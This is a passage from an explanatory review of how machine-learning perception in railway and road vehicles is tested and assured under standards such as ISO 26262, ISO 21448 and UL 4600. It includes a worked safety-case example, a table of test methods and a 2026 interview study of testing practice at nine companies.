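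The concept includes nine requirements for the test framework. For example, the simulated sensors must agree with each other and with real map data, and testers must be able to check whether the network's confidence is calibrated. If a calibrated network reports 100 objects with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should be real. Wild and colleagues describe how existing tools could meet several of the requirements, but they present no test results. The data format they recommend comes from the car industry and would need additions for railway signals and other track equipment.

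Dividing the ODD into small parts could also restore some traceability. Thomas and Conrad discuss a proposal by Schleiss and colleagues to give each part its own requirements, training data and tests. An assessor could then trace a case such as "person at a level crossing in fog" to particular images and test results. This doesn't explain what happens inside the network, and Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of safety integrity. Higher levels would need a system that can tolerate the component's errors, for example by comparing its output with a map or the output of a different detector.

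### Road: faults and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still prevent harm. Together, the ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and test methods. For software, the standard relies on these methods and doesn't set a failure rate. The third rating assumes that the car has a driver, which isn't true of a driverless car.

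A perception network can run exactly as designed, on faultless hardware, and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who apply the standard look for conditions that trigger errors, such as glare on a wet road, and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

The table covers these standards and three other documents. The entries for UL 4600 and the UN rule follow Hoss and colleagues and describe the versions from about 2020. Both documents may have changed since then.

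| Document | What it covers | Evidence about perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Reviews, tests and code coverage, graded by risk |
| ISO 21448 | Performance that is insufficient without any fault | Tests under triggering conditions, with acceptance criteria that the maker has to justify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI elements in road vehicles | Guidance that complements the two standards above, including guidance on system architecture |
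| UL 4600, voting draft | Safety cases for autonomous products | At least the rates of missed and false detections |
| UN regulation on automated lane keeping | Cars that drive themselves on motorways but may hand control back to the driver | Tests of the sensors' field of view, with small targets such as pedestrians near its edges |

These documents have different legal weight. UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. The UN regulation is part of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. An independent technical service varies the details of the test scenarios so that a manufacturer can't prepare the system for one known pedestrian position.

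The road-vehicle rules give manufacturers considerable freedom in how they test perception. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that ISO 21448 requires data sets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They propose adding difficult images to the test set so that it reveals more defects. Measured performance fell as intended in their two examples, stop signs and railway tracks. But a team would have to correct for the extra images before using such a set to estimate a failure rate.

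The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its simulation tools are credible for the purpose. Showing that a simulation matches a real car's braking would not be enough to support a claim about the car's camera. Hoss and colleagues describe a less prescriptive approach in the United States, where the road safety agency NHTSA allowed manufacturers to choose and document their own safety process.

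### The case for learning from aerospace

Carmakers were already looking for help with these problems in 2017. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held six workshops with the Swedish car industry and surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them working mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. The most popular solution was simulated test cases, which 18 respondents rated extremely promising.

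The workshop participants didn't know how to apply ISO 26262 to a neural network. They were unsure what complete test coverage would mean, and whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and use the standard's target rates for hardware failures. Both have a probability, but a worn-out chip fails at an unpredictable moment, while a network that has never learned to recognise firefighters may miss them every time.

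Borg and colleagues recommended that the car industry learn from aerospace. Of the 64 papers they reviewed, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007, and most of these were about neural networks for flight controllers that adapt to changes in the aircraft. NASA-sponsored guidance on verifying such networks included keeping the training data, network design and learning algorithm under version control, along with the code.

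That advice also suits perception networks, because a test result means little if nobody knows which data the network was trained on. The old flight experiments are less useful for choosing test images, because a flight controller works with measurements such as speed and angle. Borg and colleagues also favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that hands control to conventional software when the input looks unlike the training data.

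### How a test result enters a safety case

A safety case connects test results to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context and assumptions.

Suppose the car from the pedestrian crossing has a lidar detector as well as its camera network, and brakes if either reports a person. The team claims that both fail to report a pedestrian in time on at most one approach in 10,000. Its argument might look like this:

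- **Context:** The car is on UK roads in daylight. A detector fails if it misses the pedestrian in more than one frame out of five once the car is within 50 m.
- **Camera:** The network fails on at most 1% of approaches. The evidence is 299 independent approaches without a failure.
- **Lidar:** The detector fails on at most 1% of approaches, with the same kind of evidence.
- **Combination:** The failures are independent, so both detectors fail on at most 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of approaches.

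Each 1% bound holds with 95% confidence, so the team can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Multiplying them to claim a combined rate of 0.01% is much weaker, because the two detectors may fail together, for example when a parked van hides the same people from both sensors. If they always fail on the same approaches, the combined rate can reach 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate.

The team could test the combination directly, but that would take about 30,000 approaches without a joint failure. It could also delete the camera's detections and check that the car still brakes. This would show that the lidar can trigger the brakes alone, but not that the lidar works in the spray or behind the van that made the camera fail.

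*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes doubts about context, evidence and inference. In this example, the context is wrong if the car also drives at dusk, and the evidence is weak if annotators overlooked pedestrians in the test images. The assumption of independence raises a doubt about inference, which more images of the same easy approaches won't remove.

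Other tests can support parts of the argument, but each depends on an assumption that needs evidence of its own.

| Test | Claim it can support | Assumption it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real approaches | The failure rate is below a stated bound | The sample represents the ODD, and the labels are right |
| Metamorphic tests and corrupted images | Stated changes, such as added fog, don't cause misses | The changes resemble real ones |
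| Coverage of driving conditions | The tests include the listed combinations | The list is complete enough, and a few images per combination are sufficient |
| Mutation testing | The test set detects certain deliberate faults | Those faults resemble real ones |
| Closed-loop simulation | Late detections don't lead to a collision | The simulated sensors and vehicle behave enough like the real ones |
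| Fault injection | The car responds safely when a sensor fails | The injected faults include those that occur in service |
| Test of a runtime monitor | The car notices unfamiliar inputs or conditions outside its ODD | The monitor also recognises conditions absent from its own tests |

A coverage score can make the failure-rate evidence more believable, for instance by showing that the sample includes rain. It can't replace the failure rate, and multiplying the two numbers would be meaningless. Some researchers assign a degree of confidence to every part of a safety case and calculate a total, but the 2023 article points out that those degrees are uncertain and partly subjective.

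The same article reports continuing debate over whether anyone can make a convincing case for a complex function such as camera-based obstacle detection. It cites a comprehensive case that Burton and colleagues made in 2021, but for a simple learned function whose environment and model they could describe with high certainty. Street scenes cannot be described with that certainty, so the case has to include measures for remaining errors, and the team has to revise it as the car meets new conditions.

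### Testing at nine companies

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies put such evidence together. The study interviewed nine practitioners, including testers, engineers and managers, from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Seven of the companies were large. The interviews lasted about an hour on average.

Nearly all the practitioners described combining simulation, hardware tests and driving in no fixed order, and teams often returned to simulation after a software change. In Borg's survey nine years earlier, simulated tests had been the most promising idea. By 2026 they were routine, and practitioners were concerned about how far to trust them.

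Participants judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used to test. A simulator that is good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor effects are expensive or difficult to reproduce. Newer methods such as Gaussian splatting make scenes more realistic, but participants still saw problems with materials and reflections. One participant also reported that networks can behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for the car's computer. The second verification in EASA's W-shaped process is meant to catch this problem.

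Other problems also limited confidence in the evidence. Participants knew several ways to add scenarios but had no established method for deciding when they had enough. Some critical failures occurred only occasionally and nobody could reproduce them. Teams decided when to stop testing by combining requirements, coverage, mileage and certification results with engineering experience. Schedules and budgets sometimes limited how much they could test.

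The study can't show how common these practices are. Seven of the nine participants were contacts of the researchers or came from earlier collaborations, none worked in the United States, and Song and colleagues relied on what they were told without inspecting test records. Still, the participants' difficulties match gaps in the road standards, which let manufacturers choose many of the tests and acceptance criteria. One participant already used Goal Structuring Notation to organise the evidence but still found it hard to say what would make the car "safe enough", which was the top-level claim.
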